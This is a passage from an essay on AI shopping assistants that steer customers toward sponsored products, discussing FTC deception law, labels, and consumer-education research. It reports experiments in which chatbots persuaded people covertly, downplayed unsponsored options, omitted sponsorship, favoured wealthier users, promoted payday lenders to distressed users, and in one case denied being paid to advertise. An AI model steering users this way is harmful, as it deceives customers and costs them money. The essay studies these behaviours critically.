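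Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, all of whom knew a lot about language models, strongly rejected that idea. This supports the argument that many shoppers would read "because" as a statement about what determined the ranking. But the study was small and the participants asked about topics such as the Olympics and rainwater laws, so it cannot settle how shoppers understand an explanation shown under a product.

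## Whether people notice paid persuasion and whether labels help

Recent experiments give little support to two responses the kettle shop might make. It could accept that its assistant's reasons influence customers but deny that they fool anyone, repeating its defence that everyone knows shops promote what earns them money and adding that shoppers therefore discount an assistant's praise as they would a salesman's. It could also offer to put the word "Sponsored" beside the $90 kettle.

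### Choosing a book from a sponsored assistant

The two most relevant experiments are in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study. Of the books people saw, the researchers randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

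One group used an ordinary search page, which listed the sponsored books first without disclosing it. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the first version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

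| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is based on what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

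Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself on the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled that share, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the share was about 20 percentage points lower, but still much higher than with the neutral chatbot.

The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't prove that they had no effect. The researchers ran the labelled version two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, and the figures are roughly compatible with a true reduction of up to 12 points. Even that reduction would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

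Most people did not suspect the chatbot of bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive version reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those who talked to the subtle one. People who did notice something could usually identify which books the chatbot was promoting, with 80% accuracy for the openly persuasive version and 68% for the subtle one.

These results weaken the shop's claim that everyone discounts an assistant's praise. The FTC needs to show only that a significant minority of reasonable consumers were misled, and more than three-quarters of the people who used the persuasive chatbot reported no steering. But some of them may not have thought about whether the chatbot was biased, which is different from believing it was impartial. They might also have been more suspicious on a shop's own website than they were in a study.

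### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. Two researchers read a sample of conversations and listed eleven tactics. The researchers then used three language models to check all 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots for those tactics, and counted a tactic only if all three models detected it.

The table compares how the openly persuasive chatbot described sponsored books and other books. Each figure is a difference in percentage points.

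| Tactic | Difference |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 more for sponsored books |
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | 65 more for sponsored books |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 more for other books |
| Plausible but uncheckable claims of acclaim | 43 more for sponsored books |
| Flat, minimal description | 42 more for other books |
| Demonstrably false praise | 3 more for sponsored books |

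The chatbot also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

The two tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice both played down the other books. Conversations in which the chatbot attached caveats only to the unsponsored books were about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than conversations that treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points when the chatbot described the unsponsored books flatly and 12 points when it appealed to the reader's tastes. Superlatives did not predict the choice, probably because nearly every conversation contained them. These results are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. A reader who already preferred the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to express more doubts about the others.

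An investigator who checked each sentence in these conversations for errors would find little to object to. "The middle section is slow" may be a fair remark about an unsponsored novel, but it becomes a half-truth if the sponsored novel is just as slow and the chatbot describes that one only as gripping. The contrast creates the misleading message, so a lawyer would have to rely on net impression. The kettle assistant's reply has the same structure.

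The experiment also suggests how to prove such a case. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, differences between the books could not explain why the chatbot described one group so much more warmly. An investigator with access to the shop's system could randomly change which kettle carries the commission and count the words, caveats and compliments each one receives, without having to decide whether any single sentence was fair.

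The uncheckable praise is easier to regulate. A chatbot that says critics adored a novel is making a factual claim, and nothing in the catalogue supported such claims. Some may have been true, since a model can learn facts about well-known books in training, but that possibility is weak support under the substantiation rule.

### Customers who keep what they were steered to

One finding in the shop's favor is that people whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as everyone else to keep their chosen book when they could exchange it for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the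 search group. Roughly one in seven of the persuaded people who had first kept their book therefore gave it up after learning which books were sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine conviction, but it is weaker than it seems because about two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost seven. The choice also showed only whether people valued the book at more than a dollar, not whether they would have preferred a different book, and nobody could switch to another book after learning about the sponsorship.

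The evidence against the shop on materiality is that the persuasive chatbot led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than the neutral chatbot did. The shop would answer that this difference reflects the whole sales pitch, much of which was lawful, and not the effect of hiding who paid for it. It could add that most people in the labelled group knew about the sponsorship and chose a sponsored book anyway, so the payment can't have mattered to them.

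That argument depends on people having understood the labels. The detection score in the labelled group was only 35.1%, even though the labels identified the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot argued. The reveal changed as many minds among people who had seen labels as among people who had not. This supports their suggestion, because the reveal would probably have changed fewer minds in the labelled group if people had already learned what they needed from the labels. However, some participants may have been reacting to learning that they had been in a study of manipulation.

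The experiment provides less evidence about injury, which the FTC would have to prove separately only under the unfairness rule. Participants suffered hardly any, because the books were free and the sponsored ones were as good as the rest. In a real shop, sponsors are not a random selection, and a company may pay for promotion because its product costs more than an equally good rival. Each customer who follows the advice then loses the difference in price.

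### Models that favour the sponsor without being told to persuade

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied that situation with travel bookings. They had 23 models act as an assistant on a booking site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each simulated customer wanted a particular trip, and the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

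Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poorer. A company could therefore treat rich and poor customers differently without asking its assistant to.

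In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes interrupted to suggest a sponsored alternative. When models did this, they did not mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, and they left out the price in 21%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so the models misled people mostly by omission, as in the book experiment.

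Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A company therefore can't assume that a model which usually favours the customer will also disclose sponsorships. It also can't rely on good instructions, because GPT-5.1 generally recommended the sponsored flight more often after the researchers told it to act only in the customer's interest.

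The most expensive advice for users came in a third test, in which a person in financial trouble asked for help. The model was instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, while each of the other nine models did so more than 60% of the time. A hidden payment in this setting could cause the kind of financial harm that the unfairness rule requires.

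Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests with twelve models, ten of them freely downloadable. On average, those ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. When they raised a sponsored alternative, they left out the sponsorship 72% of the time. At first, the models appeared to omit it only 3% of the time, because the grading program also checked their private reasoning and found the word "sponsor" there. Customers never see that reasoning, so it can't count as disclosure, and investigators who include it could underestimate how often models omit sponsorship.

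Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests, and newer ones may behave better or worse. But the results show that a company can get a model to make misleading recommendations by putting a mild request in the model's instructions, without telling it to deceive anyone.

### Ads inside ordinary answers

People also use chatbots for tasks unrelated to shopping, and may be less alert to selling then. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers. They asked 179 people to use it for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

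Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw two online course providers named and assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references. When the chatbot used the stronger of the two models, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than without ads.

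This is close to the evidence a copy test would provide, because some of these people described a specific false belief. They thought the chatbot had chosen a product on its merits, but the researchers had chosen it. With about 30 people for each combination of model and ad format, the study was too small to show how common the belief is.

About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked on it. More participants, roughly 18, typed questions or complaints about the ads to the chatbot, and one reported that it had denied being paid to advertise. Such a denial would be an express false claim, which is much easier to prosecute than a missing label. A company can also label an ad correctly and still deceive customers in the chatbot's next reply.

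Once people understood that the answers contained advertising, many called it manipulative or intrusive. People rated the stronger model lower on every measure when its advertising was labelled. Customers evidently care about paid influence when they know of it, which supports treating it as material. The lower ratings also give companies a reason to make their labels easy to miss.

### What earlier research found about labels and disclosures

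Researchers had found similar problems with labels before chatbots carried ads. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people an online news article that an advertiser had paid for. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. More did when the label used a plain word such as "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the article instead of at the top, where readers tended to skip it.

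A label is most useful when it reveals something people didn't already suspect. In a 2017 study of Facebook posts, Sophie Boerman and two colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label helped people recognise advertising when the post came from a celebrity. The label added little when the post came from a brand, because people already expect brands to advertise. A shopping assistant probably falls between the two, because it belongs to a seller but talks like an adviser.

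Disclosure can also make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins. One person estimated a jar's value after a brief look from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the estimators had been told about this conflict of interest.

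The estimators trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the advisers' greater exaggeration. Their average estimate was about $14 with honest advisers, $17 with a hidden conflict and $18 with a disclosed one. Cain and his colleagues suggested that the advisers exaggerated more because they expected people to discount what they said, and may also have felt that customers who had been warned could look after themselves.

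A language model has no conscience that a warning could ease, and the models in the book experiment used almost the same tactics with and without labels. They did, however, occasionally present sponsorship as a sign of quality when labels were shown, as if somebody had selected the book with care. A company's staff could also behave like the advisers with the jars and write pushier instructions for the model once the lawyers had approved a label.

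A disclosure can also distract people from what matters. In 2004 FTC economists asked more than 500 recent mortgage customers to compare the costs of two loans. Some customers also saw how much the mortgage broker would earn, and many of them chose the more expensive loan. The figure was accurate, but people did not know how to use it.

### How chatbots label ads now

The ads in ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, appear below the answer, and each has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. Users on the Plus, Pro and business plans don't get ads, nor do users OpenAI identifies as under 18. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* described the ads as "clearly labeled as sponsored" and repeated the company's promise that they don't influence answers. In June 2026 the company shortened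 the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it to the right-hand side of the box, according to SEO Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a trade report.

Advertising in AI products is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week and introduced a more visual ad format. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that the ads had reached 26 more countries by the end of October. Google has shown ads on desktop in its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, since May 2025. Microsoft was already putting ads in Bing's chatbot in 2023.

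An ad in a box below the answer is more like a traditional search ad than like the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment. If the answer really is independent, the 61.2% figure doesn't apply to it. The main legal risk is then that users mistake the ad for part of the answer, which a clear border and label can address.

OpenAI is also testing a format closer to the experiment, called "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks on an ad can ask an agent sponsored by the advertiser about the product. According to a Korean news report by 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, the trial involves some American advertisers, and OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Someone who has clicked on a kettle maker's ad has good reason to expect a sales pitch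 for its kettles. But she then talks to a fluent, labelled chatbot with a commercial purpose, and in the book experiment such a chatbot still persuaded most people.

The risk of deception is greater when an assistant mixes advice and selling in the same reply, as the kettle shop's does. Its recommendation of the sponsored kettle is both the answer and the advertisement, so a border can't separate the two.

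### What a disclosure would have to do

The FTC accepts a disclosure only if it changes the message people take away. An experiment on political persuasion suggests what that might require. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

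Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by only 6.3 points with the fuller notice, which included the chatbot's instructions. The AI label failed because people already knew what it disclosed. They had not overlooked it, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. People who read the fuller notice learned what the chatbot was trying to do, and they argued back more.

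This may explain why labels had so little effect in the book experiment, where people learned that some books were sponsored but not how the chatbot would argue for them. The comparison is loose because people often have opinions about public policy before a conversation starts, whereas someone looking for a novel wants suggestions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested the parts of their notice only in combination, and they warn that its effect may fade as people get used to seeing it.

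Judging by the political experiment, a notice that the commission moved the kettle from third place to first would work better than the single word "Sponsored", which leaves the shopper to work out what the payment did. Stating only the amount of the commission might confuse her, just as being told the broker's pay confused the mortgage customers. The notice would have to be in the reply itself, because about half of the people in the study by Tang and colleagues missed a link in the corner. If she asks whether anyone paid for the recommendation, the assistant's answer would have to match the notice.

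Even that notice would not correct the flat sentence about the $55 kettle. In the book experiment, the tactics most closely linked to success were the ones the chatbot used on unsponsored books, which carried no label. Shoppers likewise can't learn from a label on the $90 kettle how the assistant has treated its rivals. To correct that impression, the shop would have to add something like "We also set up this assistant to make the other kettles sound less appealing." Shops are unlikely to print that. It would be easier to have the assistant describe every kettle the same way, or to separate recommendations from promotion altogether.

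Companies will be tempted to use weaker notices because effective ones reduce sales and goodwill. In the political experiment, people who had read the instructions thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. Ad placement creates a similar conflict. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected more than 18,000 human judgments of chatbot replies that differed only in where an ad appeared and whether it had a label. People tended to like a reply less when its ad was easier to notice, and labelling the ad shifted their preference towards having it at the end. A company that followed its users' preferences would therefore move labelled ads to the end, where fewer people might read them.

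A company can use a copy test to find out whether its notice works. It would show one group of shoppers the reply without the notice and another group the reply with it, then ask both why the expensive kettle came first and how well the cheaper one would have met their needs. If many people in the second group still said the expensive kettle simply fitted best, the notice would have failed, even if they all remembered seeing it. The company would need to test real shoppers rather than language models. Ai and colleagues also had eight leading language models judge the same replies, and even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two replies appeared in the opposite order.

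## Whether people can learn to resist persuasion

Companies write the labels and notices on their own assistants, and they lose sales when those notices work. An alternative is to teach shoppers to protect themselves.

People may learn to resist persuasive chatbots as they learned to deal with older kinds of selling. Most adults know that an advertiser mentions only the flattering facts and that a friendly caller from an unknown number probably wants money. They learned this mainly from being sold to, without any rule that made companies explain it. Chatbots that sell are new, so detection rates in the book experiment may be low because people haven't yet learned to recognise the technique. Education would also help against foreign sellers whom the FTC can't easily reach, and against true but manipulative replies that American law probably cannot ban. It doesn't restrict speech, so it avoids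 most First Amendment objections.

Teaching people to resist persuasion may also be cheap, since a short lesson costs far less than retraining every commercial assistant. Maier and colleagues, who tested ways for users to escape sponsored recommendations, call AI literacy in schools the highest-leverage response to advertising in chatbots. They also expect price-comparison services to limit the damage, as those services did when airfares became hard to compare. A sponsor can't charge much extra for long if checking a rival's price costs a fraction of a cent.

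### How people come to discount a sales pitch

Persuasion knowledge is what people believe about how and why others try to persuade them, and about how to cope with those attempts. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories of persuasion had ignored it. In their model, both sides have goals. For example, a shop wants to sell a $90 kettle, and a shopper wants a good kettle without spending all evening on it. The shopper draws on what she knows about kettles, the shop and selling in general. Her persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about what sellers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics affect people and whether the tactics are fair.

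Recognising a tactic changes how the shopper interprets it. If the assistant says that guests tend to notice a steel finish, she may at first take this as information about kettles. Once she suspects that the assistant chose the remark because she had mentioned being embarrassed, she also treats it as information about the shop. She may decide that the shop is pushy but that the kettle still suits her.

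This knowledge helps only if people think of it while someone is trying to persuade them. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani showed in 2000 that people who are busy dealing with a salesperson are less likely to suspect an ulterior motive than people who are watching. The difference mostly disappeared when the motive was obvious. A shopper who is describing her needs, reading replies and comparing kettles is busy in the same way, and a hidden commission keeps the motive from being obvious.

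To learn from a persuasion attempt, people also need some sign that it took place. Unwanted sales calls are easy to learn from because each one ends with a request for money. The kettle shopper gets no such sign, so she could use the assistant for years, find it convenient, and never learn that it was trying to persuade her.

### How inoculation works

Training could give people experience that they don't get from shopping. Much of the research on such training follows inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. He exposed people to a weakened argument against something they believed, along with a rebuttal, so that they could resist a stronger argument later.

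McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after meals. Reading a weak attack and its rebuttal protected these beliefs better than reading more reasons to hold them. McGuire argued that people who have never heard a belief challenged feel no need to defend it and have had no practice in doing so. The warning motivates them to defend the belief, and the rebuttal gives them practice. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the theory to AI.

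Newer forms of inoculation teach people to recognise persuasive techniques, which makes them more relevant to a shopper, who usually has no established belief about kettles to defend. A lesson might show an imaginary assistant that praises one kettle for three sentences and dismisses its rival in one, then explain how the contrast affects the reader.

### Learning from being fooled

The experiments closest to shopping are more than twenty years old. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues taught American students to judge advertisements that relied on authority figures. The students were told to heed authorities only if they were real experts on the product. Actors dressed as professionals fail this test, as do celebrities praising something outside their field.

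In the first experiment, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive, so the students had learned to tell the two apart rather than just becoming suspicious of advertising. In the second experiment, the resistance extended to advertisements the students had not seen in training. It persisted days later, when they rated advertisements in a setting that seemed unrelated to the study.

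The third experiment examined why such lessons often fail. Some students only read that people like them were vulnerable to these advertisements. Others said how convincing they found one, then learned that it had fooled them. The second group became much more resistant than the first. People readily believe that advertising works on others, so they may see little reason to apply a general lesson to themselves.

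This suggests a better lesson about chatbots than a list of warning signs. A school could have pupils choose a book with help from a persuasive assistant, then show them which books were sponsored and how the assistant had described the others. But Sagarin's students learned a rule they could apply by looking at the advertisement, since people can often see whether an endorser is an expert. When an assistant says it recommends a kettle "because it best fits what you asked for", a shopper can't tell from that sentence whether a commission moved the kettle up the list.

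### Short videos and what they change

Mass campaigns have since used inoculation, mostly against misinformation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second videos. Each used humorous examples to teach viewers about one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating or personal attacks. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

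The videos made people better at recognising the techniques, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary). They had less effect on what people trusted and still less on what they said they would share. In the first five experiments, people's judgements of which posts were trustworthy improved by 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, and their sharing decisions by 0.10 to 0.22. The last two measures matter more for shopping, because a shopper who recognises a sales technique may still buy the product.

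The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they showed some viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. Across 22,632 answers, viewers of the videos identified the technique about 5% more often than people who had not seen them. Each view cost about five cents, so each additional correct answer cost a little over a dollar. That is cheap, but the effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile.

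In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use the lesson when nobody asks them to. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the emotional language video or a control video partway through, and then kept scrolling. The emotional language video had almost no effect on what they liked or shared when the feed contained real posts. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used all five techniques. It reduced sharing only when every post in the feed was invented to test responses to emotional language.

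People can learn a skill in one setting and fail to use it in another, especially when something else has their attention. Psychologists call this the transfer problem. A shopper looking for a kettle is in much the same position as someone scrolling for amusement, because neither is focused on resisting persuasion.

Tests on real platforms haven't settled the matter. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) advertised the same video to users of Twitter, now X, and found no meaningful change in what those users posted. But only about 7.5% of the targeted users may have seen the video, so the result is weak evidence that it doesn't work.

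### How quickly the lesson fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long inoculation lasts. A written message that prepared people for a misleading claim about climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. A game in which players spread invented misinformation had a similar initial effect, 0.78, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. Videos could remain effective for a month, although Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of the emotional language video faded within 48 hours.

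People's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt to resist. Repeating the written message after eight days clearly improved memory. Reading it twice had an effect of 0.48 after 29 days, but this was not significantly larger than the effect of reading it once.

A school lesson at fifteen is therefore unlikely to protect someone choosing a mortgage at thirty-five unless something reminds her of it. Frequent purchases might remind her, if she sometimes discovers that an assistant misled her. For a large, rare purchase, a reminder in the conversation would probably be more useful, but the company would again have to provide it.

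### Discernment or distrust

Training could reduce belief in false claims just by making people more suspicious of all claims. Suppose a shopper receives 100 recommendations from assistants, half of them honest and half steered. Before training, she follows 40 of the honest ones and 30 of the steered ones. If training makes her better at telling them apart, she might follow 40 honest ones and 15 steered ones. If it only makes her more suspicious, she might follow 30 honest ones and 20 steered ones. Training would look successful in both cases if a study measured only how many steered recommendations she followed, even though in the second case she also follows ten fewer honest ones.

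Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by measuring both how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they choose one answer over the other. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2023 report that used the theory to reanalyse existing inoculation studies and challenged the claim that inoculation had taught people to spot falsehoods. The reanalysis found that two popular games made players more inclined to call any headline false, without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

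*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from four replications of an experiment with one of those games. Playing it reduced belief in false posts, as the original study had reported, but reduced belief in true posts by the same amount or nearly so. The original study included fewer true posts, which made the drop in belief in them harder to see. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a later experiment with Indian headlines, also found no significant improvement in telling true headlines from false ones.

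In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos both consistently improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from manipulative content. Two of the five researchers helped develop the videos, though this doesn't make the analysis wrong. Another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments, found that inoculation did not improve people's ability to make this distinction.

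The experiments may disagree partly because they asked people to distinguish different things. The videos teach people to recognise a technique, and the test posts either use it or don't. The game studies that found no improvement asked people to tell true news from false, and a false headline need not use any technique the game teaches. A shopping assistant's dishonest explanation may not use one either. The sentence "because it best fits what you asked for" reads the same whether it is true or false, so training in techniques can't help a shopper tell which it is. Training could help her notice one-sided praise, but only if she has the other kettles to compare.

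### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

The most encouraging recent study is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 people in total, Americans read a short warning that language models can have motives besides accuracy, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. Just afterward, participants discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their minds.

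The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This was a reduction of about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations didn't change opinions much even without the warning. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this didn't detectably make the warning more effective. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

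The result fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a notice helps when it reveals the chatbot's goal. Orchinik and Rand gave a general warning, but they too told people about motives.

A warning helped less in the book experiment than in Orchinik and Rand's. Even combined with labels, it removed only about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's effect, or about a third on the most favourable reading of the data. One possible reason is that Orchinik and Rand's participants mostly had opinions to defend, since the model usually argued against what they already thought. Someone asking for a novel to read has much less to defend.

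Every participant in Orchinik and Rand's experiments talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so the warning was always justified. The experiments can't show whether the same warning would make people dismiss honest advice, and the researchers call for tests of this.

### A game about training a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict words, imitate good answers and then choose the answers that earn the highest reward. They see how a model can learn to persuade with emotional appeals and personal details. In the study, 274 Americans either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI, and each then faced one of three persuasive agents. One asked for a charitable donation, another tried to get money for no stated reason, and the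 third recommended hotels in New York while giving priority to "Featured" ones.

The game lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. However, the data are compatible with anything from a very large effect to almost none. The researchers tested people immediately after training, and nobody paid real money.

Resistance rose against both the charity and the agent that wanted money. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. However, trained participants rated the hotel agent as more truthful than untrained participants did, at 6.2 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Fan and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because they take it as a sign that people could still recognise ethical persuasion.

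The hotel result may be less reassuring than it seems, because trained participants also found the agent more persuasive. The agent was steering people towards featured hotels. In the researchers' analysis, 15% of its sentences used scarcity to persuade and 23% presented information in a biased way. The short course may therefore have made some people more comfortable with subtle selling, even though fewer trained participants chose the hotel the agent promoted.

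The game raised participants' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who resisted. So schools that adopted such lessons could not treat higher scores as evidence that pupils had become harder to manipulate.

### Asking for a table

People might not need to resist persuasion if they could stop the assistant from attempting it. Maier and colleagues tested this by adding one of four short requests to a customer's message on the simulated booking site. The table shows how often the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

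| Added to the customer's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The best customer request worked better than any change the researchers made on the company's side. When they changed the site's instructions to put the customer first, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

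The table may not be the main reason the successful request worked. That request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and this rule worked nearly as well without a table. The rule suits flights because they differ mainly in price and schedule. Under the same rule, a shopper who wants a kettle for green tea might get the $55 model even if the $90 one would suit her better. To avoid that, she would have to name the features she cares about, but she may be using an assistant because she doesn't know which ones matter.

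The experiment tested how models respond to a well-written request, not how people behave. It doesn't show how many shoppers would think to make such a request, or would still make it a month after a lesson. The models were also given information on both flights and were not instructed to resist the request. A shop could leave cheaper kettles out of the model's input, and the table would then be neutral only about the remaining kettles.

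Shoppers might also learn not to reveal how much money they have. When Maier and colleagues varied the customer's wealth, the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight to at most 15% of customers with $500 and to about 90% of those with $200,000. The size of the commission had little effect. But a customer who hides her budget may also get worse advice from an honest assistant.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When a user in financial distress asked for help, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not test their requests in this setting. They argue that someone in financial trouble is in no position to shop around, so only safer models would protect her, not education or comparison services. Comparison services also have weaknesses. The FTC alleged that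 one, LendEDU, sold its rankings.

### What the law could expect of shoppers

If people can learn to discount an assistant's advice, a company could argue that the law should account for this. US law already judges a message by how its actual audience would understand it. Once most shoppers know that assistants earn commissions, fewer of them will take a recommendation as impartial, and the FTC will find it harder to prove an implied promise of impartiality. The argument may be stronger in Europe, where the law assumes a more alert consumer.

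Learning to resist persuasion would also matter under the unfairness rule, because it could make an injury reasonably avoidable. Asking for a neutral table takes only one typed sentence. If that became as ordinary as reading a price tag, a customer who didn't ask would have a weaker complaint about an overpriced flight. A law that always protected customers might also give them less reason to learn.

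Sagarin's experiments show that people can be taught to resist persuasion, but the evidence doesn't yet justify assuming that shoppers have learned to. A court has to ask what shoppers believe now. A company that thinks its customers understand how commissions affect its rankings can run a copy test to show it. The law can then adjust as people's knowledge changes, without assuming in advance how much they know.

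Measures that help people resist persuasion on average would also leave many unprotected. If a warning halved the persuasive chatbot's effect in the book experiment, about 17 people in every 100 would still choose a sponsored book because of the sales pitch. Not all of them would have been deceived, but a practice can break the law even if it misleads only a significant minority.

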